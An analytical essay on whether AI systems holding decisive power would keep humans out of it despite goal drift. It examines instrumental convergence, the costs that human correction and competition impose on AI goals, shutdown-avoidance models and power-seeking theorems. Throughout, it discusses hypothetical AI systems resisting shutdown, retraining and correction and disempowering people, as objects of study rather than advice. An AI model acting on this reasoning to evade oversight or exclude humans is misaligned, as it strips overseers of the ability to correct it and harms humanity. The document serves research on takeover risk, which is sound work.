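# Whether AI systems would keep humans out of power even as their goals change

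## The argument and the ideas behind it

Many people who study advanced artificial intelligence worry that humans could lose control of their future to AI systems. One argument that this loss would be permanent is that AI systems with power would keep humans out of it almost regardless of their goals, because humans with power could compete with them for resources or try to correct them. If so, humans could remain excluded no matter how the AI systems' goals changed.

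Suppose that AI systems run the world's power grids, factories and armed forces, and that no human institution can overrule them. They want to prove as many mathematical theorems as possible. If people had power, they would divert electricity and computer chips to other uses, so the systems keep them out of power. Decades later, the systems build successors but make a small design error, and the successors care nothing for mathematics. They want to return the land and seas to their state before farming. People would want fields, so these systems also keep them out of power. Then a third group of systems takes over, which wants to send probes to as many stars as it can. It needs little from the Earth, but it keeps people out of power because they might retrain it or build a rival. Humans stay out of power throughout, although the goals change and none of the systems wants to exclude them for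 its own sake.

The people in this story may live comfortably, but they lack decisive power, the ability to settle the main direction of civilisation, including who holds power next. Exclusion means lacking this power.

Accounts of a permanent loss of control usually assume that the AI systems' goals stay fixed. An AI system has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, because with different goals it would do less to achieve its current ones. If it succeeds, it will keep excluding humans for the same reasons it did at the start. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes this argument and a concern about the opposite case, in which an AI system takes over with good goals and loses them as its software improves.

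Fixed goals are a strong assumption over centuries, let alone longer. Anyone who doubts it has some ground for hope, because goals that wander for long enough might arrive at one under which humans get power back. The argument from changing goals, if it is sound, removes that ground, and evidence that AI goals drift would no longer be reassuring. Nothing in the idea of permanence rules this out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the permanent disempowerment of people who survive means that they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic means of restoring it, a definition with no reference to what the AI systems want. (Extinction would settle the matter whatever later systems wanted, so the argument has work to do only where people survive.)

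### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with its final goals. In the story above, theorems, wild land and probes are final goals, and keeping humans out is an instrumental one. Here, "wants" describes how an AI system behaves and makes no claim about its feelings. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, assumes only that the system behaves roughly as if it were maximising some objective, whether its designers specified the objective or it emerged in training.

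Agents with very different final goals can share instrumental goals. People file tax returns whether they live for music, money or their grandchildren, because trouble with the tax office gets in the way of nearly everything else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents in general follow this pattern, seeking survival, resources and power even when their final goals are very different.

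The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to improve themselves, to protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His main example, which he also used in the conference presentation published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. It will also seek space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost all goals, and its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who gets hurt. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot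 believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, which is closer to keeping humans out of power for good.

Four years after Omohundro's paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis in general terms in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. The tax return example is also his. He used it to argue against the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that few people feel about their taxes. Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with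 more or less any final goal. If both are right, an observer could infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence alone, but could still use convergence to predict some of its behavior.

Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the concept of power has little explicit role in either paper and that later researchers made it central. Bostrom came close to the idea when he wrote that an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. He added in a footnote to the published version that humans might be such threats and certainly are physical resources.

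### The four premises

The argument assumes that AI systems already hold decisive power and does not cover how they got it. Goal drift is change in the goals of the AI systems in power, either within one system or from one system to its successor. A handover is a point at which systems with different goals come to hold power.

1. *Usefulness.* Keeping humans out of decisive power helps with almost any final goal that AI systems in power might have.
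2. *Pursuit.* AI systems in power act on this: where exclusion helps with their goals, they maintain it.
3. *Range.* However the goals of those in power drift, they stay among the goals that exclusion helps.
4. *Continuity.* No handover lets humans back into decisive power.

Conclusion: once AI systems hold decisive power, humans stay excluded through any number of changes in the systems' goals.

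The reasoning works like a proof by induction. Excluding humans from power helps the AI systems that hold power at the start achieve their goals (Usefulness), so they maintain the exclusion (Pursuit). When their goals change, exclusion helps with the new goals too (Range), and humans do not regain power during the change (Continuity). The same step then applies to each later change.

The whole argument has no established single originator. Its parts come from writers who mostly had other questions in mind.

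Usefulness has the longest history, since it applies Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning to humans. Clark has worked out the part about correction, meaning human action to stop an AI system, retrain it or change its goals. If a system treats its goal as settled, it can expect to achieve less of nearly any goal when humans might override it, so it benefits from making an override less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, add that people left free to act could build another superintelligence, and the existing one might have to share the universe's resources with it. Usefulness would be false if, for a large share of the goals an AI system might have, powerful humans helped more than they hindered.

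Clark names two exceptions. The first is a goal whose fulfilment depends on the welfare of the people who hold the override. The second is an agent that expects human intervention to correct real mistakes, including mistakes about the goal. There is some disagreement about how much the first exception covers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the common thought that a system whose final goals match human goals would not disempower humanity, because doing so would conflict with those goals. Clark answers that a goal of human welfare rules out killing people but still allows a system to make sure they never use their override, since this need not hurt anyone. If that is right, keeping humans out of power would also help achieve some benevolent goals.

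Pursuit needs separate support, for reasons Thorstad (2026) gives in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Bostrom's formulation treats two claims as one: that certain things would help agents achieve their goals, and that agents will probably pursue those things. But agents usually have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks nobody has justified the even larger step from "power is useful" to "AI systems would seek it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity". His criticism applies somewhat less strongly to Pursuit than to predictions of a takeover, because the systems here already have power and the question is whether they would give any of it back, and a person who would never rob a bank may still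 keep an inheritance. Pursuit would be false if AI systems in power commonly had scruples or competing goals strong enough to outweigh what they gain by excluding humans.

Range draws on work about goal drift. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term for the possibility that later AI systems end up with goals that humans would not endorse, even if people had successfully directed the early ones. It describes one mechanism, "intrinsification", by which an instrumental goal becomes a final one. This mechanism would help the argument if it applied to exclusion, because systems that had kept humans out of power for long enough as a means might come to want this for its own sake, and then continue even if their original reasons disappeared. But drift could also lead those in power to a goal that they could serve better by giving humans a share of decisive power, and Range would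 be false if this ever happened.

The continuity premise is about events, while the other premises are about AI systems' goals and how the systems act on them. It would be false if a single event returned decisive power, or a share of it, to humans. That could happen even if every system that ever held power had wanted to keep humans out. For example, two groups of AI systems at war might both seek human allies and give them real authority in exchange for help. A failed succession might also leave humans in control of weapons or factories for long enough to matter.

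### Many possible goals and a sequence of goals

The phrase "almost any goal" covers two generalisations. One is that power is useful across the possible goals an agent might have at a single time. Tarsney explains that "most goals" in such a claim expresses ignorance about what a particular agent wants. The question is whether an agent whose goals were drawn at random, with every outcome equally likely to be the one it favours, would more likely than not have reason to seek power. Formal theorems about power-seeking make versions of this question precise, but it is still about one agent at one time.

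The argument's conclusion is about the actual goals, over time, of whichever systems hold power. It does not follow from the claim about possible goals. For example, nearly everyone with an income has a reason to file a tax return this year, whatever they care about. That is poor evidence that a given person will keep filing for sixty years, through every change in what they care about, because they may emigrate or join a monastery.

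Even if excluding humans from power helps with "almost any" goal, the exclusion may not be permanent, partly because each change of goals is another chance to land on an exception. Suppose exclusion helps with 99 of every 100 possible goals, and each change is an independent random draw. The chance of landing on at least one exception is 1 per cent in one draw and about 63 per cent over a hundred draws (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). If one exception is enough to bring humans back for good, a premise about "almost any" goal is far from enough to establish permanence, so the argument needs Range as a separate premise.

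In practice, however, each set of goals would depend on the one before rather than being drawn at random, because AI systems would design their successors, compete with one another and learn. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI types that differ in how far they are aligned with humans. After human control ends, the average degree of alignment moves towards that of the type that reproduces best, if that type is present, whatever mix human control had established. Which type reproduces best depends on how people respond to the AI systems. When people reciprocate indiscriminately, the self-directed type reproduces better than every aligned type; other responses favour some alignment. Alignment in this model is not the same as letting humans hold power, but the model does show how a population can change in a particular direction. A similar process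 might lead the systems in power directly to one of the rare goals that would readmit humans. It might equally keep them from ever reaching such a goal, in which case humans would stay excluded even if half of all possible goals would readmit them.

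## What counts as keeping humans out of decisive power

Whether a change in AI systems' goals would let humans back into power depends on what counts as having power. Humans have decisive power if any person or human institution has it, though nearly everyone alive today lacks it. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that most people might therefore notice little difference in practice if AI systems slowly took over the economy and the decisions that go with it. That may be true of daily life, but if AI systems kept humans out of decisive power, no human would make the decisions that most people can't affect. Today other people make those decisions, and most people can sometimes persuade, outvote or overthrow them.

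Decisive power includes the power to choose who rules next, which matters when the claim is that humans would be kept out permanently. Suppose a committee of people controlled only the choice of each new generation of AI rulers. It would have a share of decisive power, because it could choose rulers who would hand over the rest. People who ran every city on Earth but had no say in the succession would be in a weaker position, because they would keep their jobs only as long as the next systems let them. Humans therefore have a share of decisive power if there are some questions this important that nobody can settle without them.

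Humans can be excluded from decisive power even if AI systems don't hold it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that disruption by AI systems could make humans lose control even if the systems gained none. For example, rival AI systems might fight to a stalemate in which no human or machine could steer civilisation. Humans would be excluded in that case too, although the argument starts from the simpler case in which AI systems do hold power.

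### What people could keep

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that may overlap. A large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered. The survivors of a catastrophe that killed most people might still be able to rebuild, and if no AI systems ruled them, they would hold decisive power despite being desperately poor. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AI systems with even a slight regard for human welfare might leave people comfortable but permanently powerless, since giving everyone a good life would take relatively few of the systems' resources.

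In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) describes two links between human extinction and the loss of power. Extinction would almost certainly end human influence, although humans might leave behind a plan that AI systems carried out after they were gone. Losing power would also make extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity survives currently make many of the decisions that affect its survival.

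Bales's main contribution here is to separate three things that "disempowerment" can mean.

*Domination* means being under someone's illegitimate power. One party has power over another if it can get the other to do things they otherwise wouldn't do. This isn't always bad. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their good. Bales mostly leaves open what makes such power illegitimate, though one plausible factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. On one view, the ability to control people is enough for domination even if nobody uses it, but Bales concentrates on cases where AI systems do use it.

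*Incapacitation* means losing the ability to build a good life: to find food and shelter, form relationships and do things that seem worth doing.

*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales counts it as complete only if humans have no influence through democratic consultation, the whims of a single human dictator, or any other process in which humans play a central role.

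An AI system could gain power over people without making their lives worse. It might become rich and direct their work by employing them, which might even improve their lives. It might deal with the threat people posed by keeping them away from a small number of dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. But a system that took nearly all the available land and energy could incapacitate people without ever giving them an order.

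Disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to exclusion. People who control armies, laboratories and power stations could use them to compete with AI systems for resources or to correct those systems. AI systems could remove this threat by taking these away, and still leave people their homes, friends and interesting jobs, which would be of little use for either purpose. Domination can exist while humans still hold decisive power, for instance if an AI manager bullied its staff in a country whose human government could switch it off.

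Exclusion has a threshold, whereas humans are disenfranchised, in Bales's sense, to the extent that they lack influence. If AI rulers read petitions and granted one in ten, people would be somewhat less disenfranchised than if the rulers burned them. But people would still be excluded, because the rulers could refuse any petition whose outcome mattered to the rulers.

A broader definition of permanent disempowerment covers any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future, including extinction. Disempowered survivors are usually compared to chimpanzees, whose lives depend on human goals that they have almost no way of influencing. This definition agrees with exclusion in most cases, but it concerns humans' control over *their own* future, while exclusion concerns the direction of civilisation as a whole. Humans who govern only a small part of civilisation could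 control their own future and still be excluded.

### Does power for AI mean less power for humans?

Bales argues that the inference from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it confuses two kinds of power. Power *over* others requires someone to be dominated, but one person can gain power *to* achieve things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, and so may the patients. Instrumental convergence is a claim about this second kind of power, which money, technology and energy bring, so it does not imply that anyone else would lose power if AI systems gained it.

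Bales thinks two better arguments can fill the gap. First, AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour, or to stop them from shutting the systems down or building a competitor. This applies only while the systems are able to control people and still have something to gain or fear from them. Second, the way AI systems gain or use their power to achieve things might leave less for everyone else, because easily acquired resources are limited.

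Both arguments become much stronger if the systems have "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large scales. Who runs civilisation matters little to the goal of giving good advice on one share purchase in the next minute, but much more to the goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broad goals.

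Pamela Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), doubts that the two kinds of power are distinct. She argues that the power to do things also depends on social relations, so the two terms describe aspects of the same facts. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, replies that "people depend on one another" is a substantive claim about the world and doesn't affect the concept of power as an ability. Bales's objection holds whichever of them is right, because even if a researcher's power to cure cancer depends on hospitals and patients, it doesn't follow that the patients lose any power.

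The objection applies even to an argument that starts with AI systems already in decisive power, because humans could have decisive power at the same time. An example from Tarsney shows how. Some friends are ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them asked for something else, the others would go along with it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, because each could bring about any possible order with certainty. Similarly, AI systems might be able to settle the direction of civilisation and also be disposed to accept whatever humans decided about it. Both would then have decisive power. So the argument needs to start with humans already excluded, and AI systems holding power does not guarantee this.

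Tarsney adds that when agents want different things and are not willing to defer, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss. He leaves open exactly when this makes it useful to disempower others, and suggests formal work on the question. If AI systems and humans disagree about where civilisation should go and neither will give way, they cannot both have decisive power over it.

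Humans do not need superior force to hold decisive power. Elected governments command armies that could overthrow them, and they still govern as long as the soldiers obey. Similarly, people could have power over far stronger AI systems if those systems reliably deferred to them. The systems would have to defer even when they would otherwise act differently, because humans have no power over a system that follows their decisions only when it would have done the same thing anyway.

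### Active and passive exclusion

Humans can be excluded from power actively or passively. Exclusion is active when those in power want humans kept out and act to keep them out, and passive when it continues because nobody in power acts to end it. GSDRC's *Social exclusion*, a summary of a paper by the economist Amartya Sen, draws a similar distinction between actively fostering exclusion and letting it develop passively. For example, the people of a village are actively excluded from voting if a law bars them, and passively excluded if the nearest polling station is a day's walk away and no official thinks of opening another.

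Suppose AI systems that want to prove theorems actively keep humans out of power to protect their supply of electricity and chips. Their successors want only to watch distant stars, and they neither fear people nor need anything people might take. These successors have no reason to keep humans out, but they may have no reason to let them in either. If AI systems already control every factory and weapon, humans will stay out of power until someone acts to change that.

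Usefulness and Pursuit, the premises that exclusion helps with almost any goal and that AI systems act on this, explain only active exclusion. Passive exclusion could therefore continue under some goals that exclusion does not help. It is also less secure, because it depends on what people can do for themselves. If people tried to regain power, systems that were excluding them actively would resist, but systems that were excluding them passively might not, and people with sufficient means could then succeed. However, an attempt that threatened one of the systems' goals might give them a reason to resist, and passive exclusion would then become active.

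### Borderline cases

People are excluded from decisive power if they have no way to dismiss their AI guardians, even if the guardians look after everyone extremely well. Whether this would be a bad outcome is a separate question. One view, from the republican tradition in political philosophy, is that a friendly AI system with unchecked power would make people unfree, because it would dominate them as a kind owner dominates a pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions whether being dominated in this way would be so bad. The argument about permanence doesn't depend on the answer, since it concerns only whether the arrangement would end. People who agreed to the guardians and could withdraw their agreement would have delegated decisive power without losing it, but they would be excluded if they could never reconsider.

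Humans might also keep their parliaments and presidencies but lose the influence that once went with them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how this could happen through delegation. Institutions hand over one decision after another to systems that seem more capable or reliable. Each step is reasonable, but together the steps weaken the institutions through which people could challenge decisions or change the arrangement. The remaining officials would be excluded from decisive power, because their decisions would not take effect if the AI systems opposed them. This can be hard to tell from outside, partly because written powers can mislead. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, so few people would look to the Crown's written powers to learn who governs Britain. The record of decisions might not help either, since if human officials and AI systems never disagreed,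 it would not show which side was following the other.

The case is harder still if the systems shape what the officials want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a related problem on a smaller scale, in conversations with AI assistants. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases in which a user's view of reality becomes distorted, or their value judgments or actions are not authentically their own. This could happen to one person while humanity as a whole held decisive power. But if AI systems did it to every voter and official, the systems could get decisions that served their goals through working human institutions. Bales does not classify this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. It is better to count it as exclusion from power, because people who can only choose what the systems have led them to choose are not deciding anything. Chin and colleagues'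 definition of control supports this, since it includes the ability to set goals as well as to achieve them.

If a few humans share power with AI systems and everyone else has none, humanity is neither completely disenfranchised by Bales's strict definition nor excluded. Counting even one human ruler makes the argument's conclusion as strong as stated, though it may seem perverse to the billions of people with no say. Exclusion would end if AI systems ever gave a single person a real share of decisive power. The other people's position would also not depend only on what AI systems wanted, because the human rulers might let them in or might have their own reasons for refusing.

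The definitions differ most over humans who govern only one region. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The systems might leave the Earth alone because they care minimally about people, or because people have weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. Bales regards these people as largely disenfranchised, since they have no say in most of what civilisation does, but he leaves the choice of words somewhat open because they can still build a flourishing society. In a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, Vladimir Nesov asks, "Direction of which civilization?" He notes that a person can have autonomy without running the world, and that a state can be sovereign without ruling its neighbours.

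By the broader definition, Bales's humans may not be disempowered at all, since they determine their own future. But they are excluded from decisive power, because they do not control the main direction of civilisation. They would not be excluded if the AI systems held only a base on the Moon and nearly everything else still happened on Earth. They would also have a share of decisive power across the whole galaxy if, as well as protecting their own planet with their weapons, they could block the AI systems' choice of successors by threatening to attack.

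## Why powerful humans are a cost to most goals

People with decisive power can reduce what an AI system achieves in two ways. They can compete with it for resources, either directly or by building rival AI systems, and they can correct it by stopping it or changing its goals. The premise that keeping humans out of power helps with almost any goal (Usefulness) depends on these two possibilities, which affect different kinds of goals.

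### Competition

Competition matters most to an AI system whose goal can never be completed. A system that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can always use another power station, so it proves fewer theorems whenever people keep one for themselves. It would also lose resources to any rival superintelligence that people built. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares extend this point to AI systems that have already agreed to divide everything among themselves. Those systems would not want a newcomer, because each of their shares would shrink.

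People might directly use only a tiny fraction of the available resources. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* puts the Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or one part in two billion. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI system to give this up with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault would refuse. But this figure covers only the sunlight that reaches Earth. People with decisive power could also claim other planets or build rivals to the AI system, so it might give up far more by leaving them in power.

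Some goals take only limited resources to achieve. An AI system that wants to keep one garden alive needs water and a few robots, but has no use for a second power station. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares goals like this to hunger. Most people can eat well enough without harming anyone, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. Similarly, competition with people would matter to the gardening system only if they were likely to take its water.

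However, a system may have many goals, and *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that one unlimited goal is enough to make the whole set unlimited. For example, someone who wants oxygen and a better world soon has enough oxygen, but can keep improving the world for as long as they live. Likewise, a system with a thousand modest goals and one unlimited goal could find a use for every resource left over after meeting the modest ones.

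That is a good reason to expect competition to affect many mixtures of goals. But other goals in the mixture may count against excluding people, just as Thorstad's concern for fairness counts against robbing a bank.

### Correction

An AI system with modest goals can still fail to achieve nearly all of them if people correct it. For example, a system whose goal is to tend a garden uses hardly any resources, but the garden will die if people switch the system off.

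The longer a goal takes to achieve, the more chances people have to correct the system pursuing it. If a system's goal is to keep a garden alive for a thousand years, people have all that time to interrupt it, whereas they have almost no chance to interrupt a system that gives one piece of advice within the next minute.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model of how this risk builds up. An AI system earns one unit of reward at each step for as long as it runs, and at each step people shut it down with probability *q*. The system values a reward one step later at γ times its present value, so a γ close to 1 means that it is patient. Its expected value is then

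1 / (1 − γ(1 − *q*)).

A 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step halves what a patient system with γ = 0.99 expects, from 100 units to about 50. The same risk reduces what a short-sighted system with γ = 0.5 expects by only about 1 per cent, from 2 units to about 1.98. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved a related theorem about agents that care whether someone presses their shutdown button: the more patient they are, the more they will give up early on to influence whether the button is pressed later.

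It also matters how certain of success a system aims to be. If the gardening system aims only for a 99 per cent chance of success, it can ignore a small risk of interference. If it values every further increase in that chance, it can't ignore the risk. It also has a use for spare pumps, guards and a second water supply, so competition for resources begins to affect it too. Bales thinks that valuing even minuscule increases in probability is one of the things that make a goal broad, and that systems with broad goals might treat even minor human interference as a threat.

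Correction can mean changing an AI system's goals without shutting it down, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must try to avoid this. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that it need not. They reason that an agent fails by its own standards if it has a goal and does not take the necessary means to it, but that once it has dropped the goal, not pursuing it is no longer such a failure.

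If this objection is right, a system could accept retraining without being irrational. It might still prefer to avoid retraining, because a system with the goal of proving theorems will prove fewer of them if people retrain it to write poetry. The objection also doesn't apply to shutdown, because a system that people shut down permanently can do nothing more toward any goal.

### Adding up the cost

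The two costs can be put into one formula:

expected loss = *pL* + *r*

Here *p* is the chance that people with power would correct the AI system while it pursues its goal, *L* is its average loss if they did, and *r* is its expected loss from competition. All losses are measured in terms of the system's own goal.

Suppose that a system would score 100 if no human had any power. If people did have power, there would be a 0.1 per cent chance each year that they would correct it, which comes to about 5 per cent over the fifty years it needs, so *p* = 0.05. A correction would cost it 60 points on average, because it would usually have done some of its work by then, so *L* = 60. People's own use of resources would cost it half a point. There is also a 3 per cent chance that they would build a rival that took 50 points' worth of resources, which adds 1.5, so *r* = 2. The expected loss is

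0.05 × 60 + 2 = 5

out of a possible 100. The system expects to score 95 if people have power.

For the gardening system, *r* might be close to zero, but *pL* could still be 3. For a system that only gives advice in the next minute, both terms would be close to zero. Even with a loss of 5, excluding people might not be worthwhile, because exclusion has its own downsides.

The expected loss depends heavily on the estimate of *p*. A 5 per cent chance of correction might be reasonable for a system that people know and mostly like, but the argument about permanence concerns AI systems that have already kept people out of power. People who regained power from such systems would probably want to change them. If *p* were 0.9, the expected loss in the example would be 56 instead of 5.

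### Clark's derivation

Clark derives the correction part of this cost without saying what the AI system's goal is. The derivation has three steps:

1. The goal takes time to achieve, and during that time the system must keep running and keep the same goal.
2. While people have the power to override the system, there is some chance that they will use it before the goal is complete. They might do so out of caution, mercy, boredom or fear, and the system can't fully predict or control this.
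3. If the system expects an override to leave it with less of its goal on average, then its expected achievement is lower than it would be if people never intervened.

Clark calls the difference a discount and writes it as *d* = *vL*, where *v* is the probability of an override. This is the same as *pL*. The discount is "goal-independent" because the same steps apply whether the system's goal involves theorems, wild land or probes.

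The two situations being compared differ only in how ready people are to intervene. In both, people must supply the system with the same electricity and hardware, and their interventions must be equally severe. Otherwise the result may not hold. For example, if people started making frequent small adjustments, so that *p* rose from 0.05 to 0.2 and *L* fell from 60 to 5, the discount would fall from 3 to 1.

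Clark also gave eight models from different developers the premises in plain terms, to test whether they could work out the discount themselves. In 76 of 79 answers, the models concluded that possible intervention lowers the expected achievement of the goal. One developer's model twice declined to conclude this because the premises did not say that people would ever use their override. The objection was fair, since the discount is zero if *p* is zero. The test shows that current models can follow the reasoning, but not whether they would act on it.

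Clark describes the result as nearly analytic, meaning that once the conditions are met, it almost follows from the definitions alone. Its support for Usefulness therefore depends on how many goals and systems meet those conditions.

*The goal requires the system to keep operating.* The argument does not apply to a system that can achieve its goal almost at once, or by starting something irreversible that continues without the system. For example, a system that wants only to launch one probe loses nothing if humans correct it after the launch.

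*The goal does not itself require human welfare.* A goal can meet this condition even if it mentions people, because the test is what would fulfil it. An empty world would fulfil the goal that no human ever suffers, so the derivation covers that goal. It also covers a system that merely needs human workers, because that need is practical and could end. Goals that do require people to flourish need separate treatment, partly because people can be well off without having authority.

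*The system expects no benefit from correction.* It must expect that people's interventions will neither teach it anything useful nor prevent any of its mistakes. This is the most demanding condition because the system must be sure of its own competence as well as its goal.

The derivation also assumes that the system tries to achieve as much of its goal as it can. A system that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 90 has no reason to avoid a drop in that score from 100 to 95.

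Even where all the conditions hold, the possibility of human override may reduce a goal's expected achievement only negligibly. Hardware failures and shortages of materials also reduce the expected achievement of nearly every goal, and Clark claims only that human override does too, without saying how much it matters compared with them. Clark adds that the reduction is tiny for a well-behaved system, because people have little reason to intervene. This is less reassuring about systems that already exclude people from power, since the exclusion would give people a reason to intervene.

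### When correction helps

If an AI system expects people to catch its mistakes, the discount can become negative, meaning that the system expects to achieve more of its goal when people can override it. Clark points out that this can happen even if the system is certain of its goal, as long as it doubts its ability to achieve it.

In the example above, suppose that only a fifth of corrections would be interference that costs the system 60 points. The other four fifths would stop mistakes that would each have cost it 90. The average loss from a correction is then

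*L* = 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 90 = −60,

and the total expected loss is 0.05 × (−60) + 2 = −1. The system does slightly better if people have power, despite the resources it loses to competition.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a game in which a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a human decide. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. They note that even a robot that knew exactly what the human wanted could need oversight, because the human might know a crucial fact about the world that the robot doesn't.

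For example, suppose a robot plans to build a dam. The dam has a 90 per cent chance of working, which would be worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, which would be worth −50. If the robot builds it without asking, the expected value is 9 − 5 = 4. If local engineers know whether the rock is sound and will stop the project only if it isn't, the expected value rises to 9. But if people stop half of all dams at random, it falls to 2.

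Human oversight helps only if people stop the right plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. Even if the car had a fault, the toddler would be very unlikely to notice it and respond sensibly, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Clark likewise expects correction to become less valuable as AI systems become more competent. If AI systems kept improving for centuries after they took power, people might end up in the toddler's position.

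People would also have to stop plans that are bad *for the AI system's goal*. The engineers and the robot both want to avoid a collapse. But if people shut down a theorem-proving system because they need its electricity for heating, they are not correcting a mistake about theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on could lead to disaster, and that many AI systems would then prefer to stop. This argument applies to systems that would regard the disaster as bad. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects AI systems to be indifferent to what people want needs to defend that assumption.

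Even when people know something useful, an AI system may be able to learn it without giving them any power. The engineers could tell the robot that the rock is unsound. The robot would need to let them stop the dam only if it expected to ignore good advice, or if they wouldn't share what they knew without a say in the decision.

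## How many possible goals make power useful

Powerful humans greatly hinder some goals and barely hinder others. Whether keeping humans out of power helps with almost any goal (Usefulness) therefore depends on how many goals fall into each group. A theorem can cover "most" possible goals even though nobody can list them all. The method is to describe one situation exactly, draw an agent's goals at random, and work out how often the agent would prefer to keep more options open.

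*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways an agent could assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so four of the six possible agents go right. They don't need a special fear of death to do this. Going right leaves two endings open and going left leaves one, so an agent's favourite ending is more often on the right. With nine fruits instead of two, nine agents in ten would go right.

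"Most goals" here means most ways of assigning a fixed set of values to the possible outcomes, not most of the goals that anyone has had or is likely to have.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can apply even to an agent that is bad at getting what it wants. It covers any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that whenever its settings send it to the ghost, swapping some of those settings would send it to a fruit. It would not cover a procedure that walks into the ghost whatever its settings, or an AI system that shared power with people out of fixed habit, whatever its other goals.

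### Counting goals by symmetry

The Pac-Man result extends an earlier theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). In that paper's model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and collects a reward in each. The reward function, which sets the reward for each state, represents the agent's goal. The agent acts optimally, and γ measures its patience, as in Saklakov's model of shutdown.

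They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent in a dead end has a power of 1/2, because it collects the same random reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

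The theorem rests on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left, plus something more. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, in which the side with more options never loses. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a dead end, so most reward functions favour avoiding it if agents care about their average reward in the long run and have other states to settle in.

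Requiring that exclusion help with at least as many goals as it hinders is a low standard, and even a clear majority of goals is much less than "almost any goal". If exclusion helped with only two thirds of all goals, the chance that it would help with all of ten goals drawn independently at random would be less than 2 per cent.

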